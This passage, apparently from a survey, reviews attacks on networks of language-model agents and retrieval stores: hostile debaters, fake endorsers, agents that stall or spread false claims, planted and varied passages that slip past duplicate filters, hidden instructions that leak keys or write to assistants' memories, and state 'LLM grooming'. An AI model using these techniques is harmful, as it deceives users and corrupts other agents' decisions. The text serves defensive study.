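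*Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, attaches past violations to the principal, so registering a new agent does not erase them. It penalises most agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business. It also groups agents whose lists of endorsers overlap heavily. The threshold is 0.8, measured as the number of endorsers on both lists divided by the number of different endorsers across the two. Two agents with nine endorsers each, eight of them shared, would reach it, because they have ten different endorsers between them. The designers chose these thresholds while the system was small, and how they perform under attack is still unknown.

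## False participants in networks of language-model agents

Limits on false identities reduce how many hostile agents an attacker can add, but they rarely keep all of them out. How much harm the remaining ones do depends on how honest agents respond to their messages. Most experiments on this question give hostile instructions to one member of a fixed-size group rather than adding an agent, so the group loses an honest agent when it gains a hostile one. They therefore somewhat overstate the effect of adding one hostile agent, but an injection-only adversary can add several.

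### One adversary in a debate

In a debate among language models, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and may revise its own. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates among three models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. They then gave one of the three a wrong answer and told it to convince the others. The final vote's accuracy fell by 10 to almost 40 points.

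The study dates from June 2024 and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three small open models, so the range is a poor guide to current systems.

Part of the drop would occur even if the false agent persuaded no other model. Suppose each honest model is right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the correct answer needs two of the three votes. Three honest models then reach the correct answer 89.6 percent of the time. If one of the three always votes for a wrong answer, the other two must both be right, which happens 64 percent of the time. Models often share errors, so the real loss from the vote alone is probably smaller.

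The change in accuracy between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion, because the adversary votes in both. In groups of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points, and the honest models increasingly agreed with the adversary. In groups of GPT-4o, the change ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 9, and agreement with the adversary declined on all four sets of questions. But when the adversary could pick the most convincing of several drafts, the GPT-4o groups' accuracy on the questions about misconceptions fell by 5 points instead of rising by about 3.

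Amayuelas and colleagues also found that adding agents or rounds made only a limited difference. Their adversary was an existing member of the group. An adversary added to the same debate would face three honest votes instead of two, and its vote would matter only when those three were split. The evidence on persuasion applies more directly to added adversaries, since honest models read an argument the same way whether it comes from a new agent or a captured one.

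### How an opinion spreads through a network

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such discussions with an equation that sociologists developed for people, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Let b_i(t) be the probability that agent i gives to an answer after round t, and s_i its opinion before the discussion. Then

b_i(t+1) = γ_i·s_i + (1 − γ_i)[α_i·b_i(t) + (1 − α_i)·Σ_j w_ij·b_j(t)].

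Here γ_i is the agent's stubbornness (how strongly it returns to its starting opinion), α_i is how firmly it holds its current opinion, and w_ij is the weight it gives to neighbour j. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the purchasing assistant starts out 90 percent sure that a reseller is reliable, while the agents it consults average 10 percent. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, its next opinion is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 58 percent.

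If honest agents have no stubbornness at all, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually brings everyone connected to it round to its opinion. It needs neither a good reputation nor a good argument. If honest agents do keep some attachment to their starting opinions, they settle somewhere in between. The outcome then depends on ψ, the share of an agent's final opinion that comes from its neighbours:

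ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α)/(1 − α + γα).

An attacker's influence also depends on its position in the network. One example has six agents, including one attacker that never changes its opinion, with ψ = 0.5 and equal weights. In a star-shaped network, where every agent talks only to a central one, the attacker contributes 58 percent of the group's average final opinion if it is at the centre and 23 percent if it is at the edge. If everyone talks to everyone, it contributes 31 percent.

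Abedini and colleagues tested this order on six language models, with 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing tools. They considered only questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker, and counted an attack as successful when an honest agent started with the right answer and had a wrong one after ten rounds. The success rate was 65 percent when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, 33 percent in a fully connected network and 24 percent when the attacker was at the edge of a star. This order matches the model's prediction, but the rates measure something different from the shares above, so the similar values are a coincidence.

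The equation accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' opinions, depending on the language model. When the researchers fitted it to the first seven rounds of discussion and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent. The second test may be easier than it looks, because discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting the last rounds mostly means predicting no change.

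The attacker was again an existing agent acting on hostile instructions, rather than an added one. According to the model, this difference matters little when there is only one attacker. If a false agent joins six honest agents instead of replacing one of them, its share in the fully connected network falls from 31 to 27 percent. Its position matters more, and an outsider can rarely become the agent that coordinates everyone else's work. The purchasing assistant is the centre of a star, since it questions advisers who do not talk to one another, so a false adviser starts in the weakest of the three positions.

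Adding false agents increases their combined weight, but with diminishing returns. By the same formulas, one false adviser alongside four honest ones contributes 12.5 percent of the assistant's final opinion, and twelve alongside the same four contribute 40 percent. No number of false advisers can contribute more than ψ, which is 50 percent here. This limit protects the assistant only if it has a well-founded opinion before it asks anyone. If it knows nothing about a reseller, nearly all of its final opinion comes from others.

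Honest mistakes also spread more easily through central agents. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, simulated networks of six agents with no defence and found that false claims spread most in those with a few highly connected members, where each agent that held a false claim passed it on to about 1.2 others. Six agents are too few to show much about how the shape of a large network affects spread, but the result is consistent with a hostile agent being dangerous at the centre.

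### Trust based on past answers

The most direct remedy in this model is to give the attacker less weight. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner ask some questions whose answers it already knew. The owner turned each agent's record on these questions into a trust score and showed it beside the agent's messages. The honest agents had instructions to follow high-scoring agents instead of the majority.

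The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the last two rows, the attacker answers the ten test questions correctly and turns hostile afterwards.

| | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Scores fixed after ten test questions | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| No test beforehand, scores updated during the work | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
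| Patient attacker, scores fixed after the test | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Patient attacker, scores updated after the test | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

Trust scores helped in nearly every case against an attacker that was hostile from the start. The exception was MiniMax-M2.5, which did worse when the scores changed only during the work. Fixed scores were far worse than none against the patient attacker, because the honest agents now had instructions to follow that attacker. Updating the scores recovered much of the loss, but three of the five models still did worse than with no scores. This is a worst case, since the attacker knew which questions were the test.

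A false agent that joins an open network has no track record. One version of the defence started every agent with a middling score, so a distrusted agent could get that score back by rejoining under a new name, unless scores were tied to principals. Even tying scores to principals would not help against an agent that answers every test question correctly and lies only about one reseller, and such an agent is easy to run with a capable language model.

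### When a few agents look like many

Language models also tend to conform, moving towards the answer most others give. *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models conformed whether or not their own first answer was right. Uncertainty played a central role in those experiments, and the order of the replies and the stated identities of the other agents also changed how strongly the models conformed.

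Cui and Du exploited this tendency by taking over a few existing agents through material those agents read. Each captured agent then wrote messages that looked like answers from several agents. The attack had a strong effect even when the attacker controlled one agent in six. Cui and Du measure a debate's safety margin as the number of agents with the right answer minus the number with a wrong one. With six agents and one captured, the margin is 5 − 1 = 4. If the captured agent appears to speak for ten others as well, the margin becomes 5 − 11 = −6.

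Ordinary software can stop this version of the attack. The program that carries the messages can identify who sent each one, so it can label each message with its sender and pass on only one answer per sender. But this check accepts real sybils, because each has its own valid name.

Cui and Du argue that ordinary sybils have less effect on a debate because each agent reads a fixed number of replies, so false agents must compete with honest ones to be read. This limit helps only if the attacker cannot supply most of the replies an agent reads. If the purchasing assistant picks ten advisers at random from a registry in which 90 percent of the agents are false, about nine of them will be false.

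Kavathekar and colleagues also tested groups of hostile agents, which were existing members with altered instructions. They tested 30 combinations of model and layout using one popular framework. Colluding agents succeeded in at most 16 percent of cases in 29 of those combinations, and in 34 percent in the remaining one. A single agent that produced wrong or nonsensical output succeeded in 20 to 70 percent of cases.

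The colluding agents had to complete their harmful task together, and in several cases one did its part while the other failed. The test measured coordinated action, which is harder than repeating the same false opinion, so the results don't show that groups of attackers are weaker than lone ones. The models were also old and included GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0.

### Voting rules that tolerate hostile agents

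In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) combines agents' opinions with a fixed rule instead of a discussion. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system then takes the geometric median of the scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move this point less than they would move an average.

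The rule assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. The design does not restrict who may join either group, so an injection-only adversary can attack this assumption by adding dishonest participants.

One of Jo's tests starts with eight honest evaluators and adds as many as seven hostile ones, which give full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose an honest answer with six hostile evaluators but failed with seven, even though the honest evaluators were still in the majority.

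In this example, the geometric median tolerated only one more hostile evaluator than a plain average would have. The eight honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the hostile answer 181. Each hostile evaluator added 100 points to the hostile answer, so a plain average would have chosen correctly with five hostile evaluators and failed with six, at 781 to 710. This is a single question, and the hostile answer contained advertising and altered numbers that honest evaluators could easily spot. A subtler answer would probably need fewer hostile evaluators to win.

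Natural language causes problems that classical voting protocols do not address. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that even honest agents interpret vague messages differently and that their principals want different outcomes. A harmful message can also be valid by itself, so a protocol may have no fault to detect.

### Delay and false claims

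Chugh and colleagues tested this with agents that arranged meetings for a professor and several teaching assistants. In the first version, all the agents ran on GPT-5.4. In the second, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. With three honest assistants and private messages, the agents booked the meeting in 70 percent of runs in the first version and 100 percent in the second. When one assistant's agent replied promptly but always had an excuse, the rates fell to 20 and 40 percent. With group messages, the rates fell from 90 percent in both versions to 0 and 30 percent. Each original figure comes from only ten runs.

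The researchers replaced an honest agent with the stalling agent, and the meeting task did not specify how many people had to attend. A newcomer could cause the same delay only if others wait for its agreement. A rule that lets the purchasing assistant proceed after a deadline, or with five replies out of seven, would remove most of the newcomer's ability to delay the task.

In another test, one agent made a single false statement, telling another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. When all the agents used GPT-5.4, the recipient acted on the claim in every run, sometimes after noting that nobody had verified it. In the mixed version, it did so in 20 to 30 percent of runs. The researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4, so the difference doesn't show that the other model is safer.

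In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study agents that stay polite and plausible while they slow a group down or steer it towards a worse solution. Their threat model covers agents present from the start and agents that join during the work, although the experiments created both by changing group members' instructions. The agents lowered success rates and raised costs in all three network layouts tested. One proposed defence is to expel an agent once it is detected, but in an open network this works only until its owner registers another.

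### Newcomers on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tests false participants more directly. The company's internal platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal and active every few minutes. They posted in forums, sent private messages and traded goods. Agents set one another's reputation scores by voting, and a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools.

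In the test closest to an injection-only attack, one attacker registered three new agents with official-sounding names. All three contacted each target about an invented audit, and each said the other two could confirm it, so a target that tried to check the story was asking the attacker again. Many targets complied. One disclosed whom it had been messaging and when, and another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions.

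The attacker needed only ordinary registration, so this result applies fully to adversaries that can only add to a network. But Microsoft Research gives no success rate and does not compare three senders with one. The official names and the cover story may have contributed as much as the apparent agreement among the senders.

Votes also failed to correct a false accusation. An attacker persuaded one well-regarded agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then encouraged a few others to support the post. It drew comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence, and the comments totaled 299. An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker neither posted publicly nor took over any agent, so a limit on the number of false identities would have made no difference. In a third test, a message with harmful instructions passed through all six agents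 in the group, and each disclosed private data. The message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes without further action by the attacker, so removing the attacker's agent might not have stopped it.

Microsoft contrasts these results with an earlier simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to text written to override its instructions. In the network of agents, even GPT-5 struggled. Both the models and the attacks differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network, but it does show that a good result in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another. A small fraction of the platform's agents became more cautious, which limited how far some attacks spread.

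### Many agents per person

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how far agents can outnumber people. An investigation by the security company Wiz in early 2026 found more than 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 identified human principals, an average of roughly 88 agents per person.

This ratio does not by itself show an attack, which would require owners to pass their agents off as independent. A person may use separate agents for separate jobs, and an experimenter may register hundreds that never post. The average could also come from a few owners with enormous numbers of agents. But any vote that counted agents instead of owners would give owners an average of 88 votes each, even if none of them intended to deceive.

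### Numbers or content

The experiments on hostile agents fit two explanations. Honest agents may follow a false answer because many others appear to give it, or because something in a message convinces them.

There is stronger evidence that the content of a false agent's messages matters. A single adversary with no support from other agents changed the answers of older models, and better arguments increased its effect. One false claim about a cancelled appointment was enough to change a calendar. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, all six agents that received a single message revealed private data in response.

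The number of false agents probably matters too, given the earlier work on conformity, but the attacks that used several also changed the content of the messages. Those in Cui and Du's attack included reasoning and claims of authority, and the three false auditors at Microsoft had a cover story. Repetition is another confound, since the attacker in Abedini and colleagues' experiments defended the same answer for ten rounds. A cleaner test would compare the same argument sent by one agent and by ten, and separately vary the argument with the number of senders fixed.

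The two explanations call for different defences. If the number of agents is the problem, the purchasing assistant's software should count the votes, allowing one per principal. It can show the model each distinct argument once, without saying how many agents repeated it. Limits on false identities then directly reduce the attacker's influence.

Those limits help much less when the problem is the content of an agent's messages, because one admitted agent may be enough to cause harm. The assistant can record its own ranking of laptops before it reads anyone's advice, so that any later change is visible. If the software then refused all changes, some of the benefit of discussion would be lost, but it could instead request evidence for them. For example, if another agent claims that a reseller has cancelled an order, the assistant should check with that reseller through a contact it already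 has, however many other agents repeat the claim.

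## Planted documents in shared knowledge stores

The purchasing assistant can ask another agent for evidence to support a claim, but much of what the assistant reads comes from its store of web pages. Since 2024, researchers have measured how few documents an attacker needs to plant in such a store.

### Two conditions for a planted document

Zou and colleagues studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then adds five texts to the store. The attacker cannot read the store or send questions to the reader. In the harder test, the attacker cannot examine or query the retriever either.

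Each planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the k texts most relevant to the question, and the reader must give the false answer when given only that text.

A planted text usually has to meet both conditions, being retrieved and giving the false answer. One test used 100 questions, a store of 2,681,468 honest texts, and Google's PaLM 2 as the reader. Texts that the retriever always picked but that gave no answer succeeded 3 percent of the time. False texts written without regard to the retriever made up about half of the five texts retrieved for each question and succeeded 69 percent of the time. Texts designed for both conditions made up 96 percent of those retrieved and succeeded 97 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, however, the plain false texts did as well as the designed ones, so an attacker may sometimes need no special skill.

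All the questions had short factual answers, and an attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on the first set fell from 97 to 92 percent. The models tested are long out of date, so the exact rates matter less now than why a store of millions of texts gave so little protection.

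### Why adding acts as replacing

The reader sees only k texts, however many the store holds. Every planted text that gets in therefore pushes an honest one out.

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the relevance scores of the honest texts for some question, and p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … those of the planted texts. If j planted texts are to fit among the top k, at most k − j honest texts can stay. Ignoring ties, the reader sees at least j planted texts exactly when

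p_j > s_(k−j+1).

When the system retrieves the five highest-ranked texts (k = 5), the attacker gets at least one text in if its best text ranks above the fifth-best honest one. It takes all five places if its weakest text ranks above the best honest one. In the store that Zou and colleagues used, five planted texts could make up everything the reader received, although they were only about 0.0002 percent of the texts in the store (5 out of 2,681,473).

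This condition involves only the few best-matching honest texts. If the company added a million gardening pages to its store, the attacker's share of the store would shrink, but the assistant's answers about laptops would be just as easy to change. The attacker's share is therefore a poor measure of risk. The number of honest pages that answer a particular question well is more useful.

An attacker who can only add texts still has less power than one who can delete them. Planted texts push the lowest-ranked honest texts out of the top k results first, so displacing the best honest text takes k planted texts that all outscore it. The honest texts also stay in the store, so a different question or a larger k can still retrieve them.

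Raising k, the number of texts retrieved, helps the defender when the attacker needs a majority of those texts, but can hurt when one planted text is enough. Zou and colleagues found that the attack worked less often once k exceeded the number of planted texts, because honest texts took the remaining places. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings and found that raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance of a planted text reaching the reader by about 9 percentage points.

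Pereira and colleagues also gave the system a second copy of the same collection. If the copy was clean, planted texts ranked about 1.7 places lower on average, because duplicates of the genuine texts competed with them. If the attacker had planted texts in both copies, nearly all of that benefit disappeared. A retriever that followed links between documents was 17 percentage points less likely to pick up a planted text than one that matched keywords, although that advantage may be specific to the planted texts in this test.

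### Many questions and rival attackers

An attacker who needs five texts per question would have to plant 10,000 texts to influence 2,000 questions. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 100 in *UniC-RAG*. Their texts changed the replies to more than 90 percent of questions in sets of 500 to 2,000 on varied subjects, so one text could influence about 20 questions.

This attacker knows which retriever the system uses and wants the same result every time, such as a refusal to answer or a link to a harmful website. An attacker who wanted a different false answer to each question would probably still need separate texts. But a dishonest reseller targeting the purchasing assistant may only want a link to its shop in every answer, whether the question is about laptops, monitors or cables.

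Attackers with different aims also compete with one another, because the reader receives a fixed number of texts. *PoisonArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attack methods on the same questions, with each attacker able only to add documents, up to a fixed budget. One method succeeded on 73.8 percent of questions without a rival and another on 49.0 percent, yet the second did better when the two competed directly. Success rates from tests with one attacker are therefore a poor guide to contested questions, such as which laptop is best. Competition between attackers doesn't necessarily help the honest pages, because the attackers' documents may still take all the places.

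### Passages that look independent

Lee and Kim tested what they call polymorphic sybil poisoning, in which six passages support the same false answer in different words. Identical copies would be easy to spot. On average, 32% of the different words across a pair of passages appeared in both.

The table gives the results for 2,982 questions, as percentages of all replies. The planted passages competed with real ones for ten places.

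| Reader | Correct, no attack | Correct, attack | Attacker's answer | Declined to answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7 | 34.9 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 46.4 | 32.0 | 15.8 | 23.5 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9 | 27.3 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 36.7 | 27.4 |

Across these readers and two retrievers, the share of replies with the attacker's answer rose by the 13.5 to 20.9 points reported earlier. Lee and Kim stress that refusals and other wrong answers made up 47 to 66 percent of replies under attack, and that a success rate leaves these out. But the attack did not cause most of them. With Qwen2.5-72B, their combined share was 52.1 percent without an attack and 47.4 percent with one. Refusals became less common under attack with every reader, which suggests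 that the planted passages sometimes led a reader to answer when it would otherwise have refused.

Refusals did rise in the test described earlier, in which six of ten fixed passages were planted. Four of the five readers declined 36 to 49 percent of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 19.5 percent and gave some other wrong answer to 41.0 percent, although it gave the attacker's answer almost exactly as often as Qwen2.5-72B did. Part of that 41.0 percent comes from counting unfinished replies as wrong, since the model ran out of space on 14 to 23 percent of questions. The difference between a refusal and a wrong answer matters to the company because an assistant that declines can pass the order to an employee, while one that answers wrongly may place it.

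Lee and Kim used the same fixed arrangement to compare varied passages with near-identical ones, on 500 questions with Qwen2.5-72B:

| Percent of replies | Six near-identical passages | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0 | 22.8 |
| Correct | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| Declined to answer | 38.2 | 30.8 |
| Other wrong answer | 41.4 | 27.2 |

The near-identical passages lowered accuracy slightly more than the varied ones, but they rarely produced the answer the attacker wanted. The varied passages produced that answer more than five times as often. The reader may have treated them as independent sources, although the test covers only one reader and one mix of passages.

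Variety among planted passages also helps them get past filters that look for duplicates. In the table, a false alarm is a pair of honest passages on the same topic that the filter wrongly flags.

| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Varied groups caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Similar meaning, 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
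| Similar meaning, 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Similar meaning, 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting is less usable than it looks because false alarms add up across pairs. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent means an average of 0.8 wrongly flagged pairs per question, and a rate of 12.1 percent means more than five. Honest reviews of one laptop resemble each other because they describe the same laptop, so a strict filter would discard some of the agreement that makes them useful.

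Lee and Kim also tried a filter that flags text that is very predictable to a small language model. It caught 99 percent of the varied groups, but they don't report its false-alarm rate, and it might also flag a lot of ordinary prose.

### Why the success rates differ so much

The attacker's answer appeared in 97 percent of replies in the test by Zou and colleagues, but in at most 22 percent in the first test by Lee and Kim. The number of passages retrieved probably explains much of the gap. Zou and colleagues planted five texts and retrieved five passages. Lee and Kim planted six texts and retrieved ten passages, of which only about four were planted on average. For 90 percent of questions, the ten also included a passage that supported the correct answer. Zou and colleagues had also found that the attack succeeded less often when planted texts were a minority of the passages the model saw.

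The planted passages were also weaker. A small model wrote them. When Lee and Kim checked 100 groups by hand, only 76 met their strict standard for supporting the false answer. In the fixed arrangement, the attacker's answer appeared 3.6 points more often with those 76 groups than overall.

The scoring method seems to make little difference. Lee and Kim required the reply to match an accepted answer exactly, while Zou and colleagues looked for the false answer anywhere in the reply. When Lee and Kim tried looser scoring, their measures of how the attack changed replies moved by at most 2 points.

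Better reader models could also explain some of the gap, but four of the five in the newer test date from 2024 and the other from 2025. Neither test shows how a model from 2026 would respond.

### Tests on newer models

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, most of them released that year. Each model searched the web to answer 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and the attacker wanted it to recommend a particular product or service. The researchers put planted pages in the first place, or the first three places, of a list of up to ten search results. Their rates therefore apply only when an attacker has already got a page into the top results.

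The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model recommended the attacker's choice.

| Model | One page posing as an institution | Three pages that seem independent | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
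| Average of all 13 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

The choice of model made more difference than the subject or the type of attack. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attempt in this test, and newer models are not safe as a group.

The two most resistant models seem to have avoided being misled in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some results as looking coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less than the other models examined, and Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. Relying on training is a good defence for questions about established medicines or tax rules, but a poor one for the purchasing assistant, which needs last week's prices.

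The number of apparently separate sources again made a large difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, one planted page succeeded 39 percent of the time, two different pages 55 percent and three different pages 77 percent. Repeating a single page from a supposed institution made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted pages further down the list. Extra pages helped the attacker only when they looked distinct, which fits the comparison of near-identical and varied passages. But each distinct page also added new text and a new type of source, so the test doesn't show whether agents respond to the number of sources or to their content.

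Of the failed attempts with three pages that cited one another, 15 percent still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's aim without an outright recommendation. An operator who counts only successful attacks would miss these shifts.

A model can repeat a planted falsehood even when truthful pages are available. In one example from *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a planted article with a false figure ranked first in the search results, above truthful articles. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and gave the false figure with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure, so those errors came from how it judged the articles rather than from retrieval.

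### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

A planted document can contain instructions for the model instead of false facts, which makes it a form of prompt injection. Many tests of such attacks give the instructions directly to the model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a retriever would select documents containing such instructions. Across 11 collections, the retriever never selected planted text that had not been adapted for retrieval when given ordinary questions, because legitimate documents on the subject always matched the questions better.

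This barrier stops careless attackers more than determined ones. Chang and colleagues found that planted text adapted for retrieval reached the top results almost every time. In one test, a user asked only for a summary of emails on a common subject, and a single planted email led a group of GPT-4o agents to leak login keys in over 80 percent of trials.

Once a model reads the text, false facts tend to work better than orders. Zou and colleagues found that planted falsehoods succeeded on 97 percent of the first set of questions and planted orders on 62 percent. The gap arose partly because the retriever returned the orders less often. Chen, Ren and colleagues compared the two more directly by hiding either orders or false evidence in the same parts of a page, out of human visitors' sight. With Gemini 3 Flash, the orders succeeded 2.3 percent of the time and the false evidence 18.2 percent.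 Across all 13 models, the averages were 0.3 percent for orders and 2.4 percent for false evidence.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in web pages, since pages should not be giving it any, but they cannot train it to ignore facts there, because it searches the web to find them. A filter that looks for instructions would not flag a page that gives a false price. Planted instructions are still more dangerous than false facts when they work, because they can trigger actions unrelated to the question.

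### Writing to shared memory

A planted page affects only the answers for which the retriever picks it, unless an agent saves the page's claim in shared memory.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier attacks, MINJA and MemoryGraft. MINJA used only queries to get an agent to save harmful entries. MemoryGraft planted records of supposedly successful past tasks, which the agent later retrieved and imitated. Such records could be especially effective against the purchasing assistant, which might order from a reseller again because the last order apparently went well.

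Companies already try to write to assistants' memories for commercial reasons. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some websites' "Summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions. Clicking one told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures include attempts that may have failed, but they show that injection-only attackers include ordinary businesses as well as criminals. A memory entry can remain for months after the click, and the user may never learn why the assistant prefers one supplier.

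Yu, Wang and colleagues put one hostile agent and five honest ones in a network with a searchable collection of web pages. The hostile agent used messages and articles to promote a claim about something that doesn't exist. In each round, the honest agents searched the collection, read messages and updated their private memories. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find.

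The table gives the average share of honest agents that accepted the claim after ten rounds, over 540 claims and three network layouts.

| Model | Accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5% |

When the researchers asked the ten models about the false claims directly, with no messages or articles to read, none accepted more than 9.1 percent of them. A model that rejects a false claim when asked directly may therefore still accept it in a network. The hostile agent also sent messages, so this effect cannot be attributed to the planted articles alone.

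These rates come from claims about things that don't exist. No honest source had written about them, so no page contradicted the claims. That may also explain why showing agents ten search results instead of three hardly changed acceptance. Showing more results helps by adding honest pages on the question, and here there were none to add.

In a further test with two small models, Yu, Wang and colleagues removed the hostile agent after five rounds but left its articles and the honest agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point. The result doesn't show whether the articles or the memories sustained that acceptance.

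Correcting the claim worked better than removing its source. Without any correction, 84.4 percent of honest agents accepted the claim at the end. Articles refuting it lowered this to 57.1 percent, and a correction sent directly to every agent lowered it to 27.8 percent. A company that discovers a planted page would therefore have to delete it and also find the notes that its agents had based on it, which is feasible only if each note records its source.

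### Planted content on the real web

Yu, Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 case that closely resembles these experiments. An investigation in China found that paid services had published promotional articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice. The services didn't have to alter any existing pages, and there were no honest reviews of the wristband to outrank.

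The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It had 150 domains in dozens of languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard audit reprinted by the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network mostly copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder noted that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network published so much for so few readers, some researchers suspected that its real audience was AI models, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

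NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this reading. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites because reliable sources have published little on some subjects, which they call data voids, and not because anyone has successfully manipulated the models. Similarly, in an informal check described in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's stories as false and linked to fact-checkers.

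Later audits found higher rates than Alyukov and colleagues did. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. About one in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, 31 percent used the claims without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they were data voids. About 70 percent of the 128 answers from each model on contested topics repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

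These percentages don't show a trend, because the audits used different questions and counted different things. The NewsGuard and GDI tests were designed to find weak spots, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. A planted page is retrieved when it ranks above the k-th best honest page, and a data void may contain fewer than k honest pages. The same network could therefore fail on almost every question and still supply most of the answer to a few neglected ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason. An attacker can also create a data void by inventing an event, because no reliable outlet will have covered it.

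The audits cannot show whether a Pravda page cited by a chatbot was planted for it or was written for people and happened to match the question. The answer is equally wrong in both cases, but the remedies differ. If there are too few reliable pages, someone can publish more, or the chatbot can admit that it has found little. If an attacker can produce a new page for each new question, the operator also has to limit how much any one source contributes.

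The purchasing assistant often encounters data voids. A laptop that went on sale last week has few honest reviews, and a new reseller may have none. The assistant's model also has the least training knowledge of these subjects, so the assistant relies most on retrieved pages where an attacker needs to plant the fewest to fill the results it retrieves.

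## Defending retrieval against planted documents

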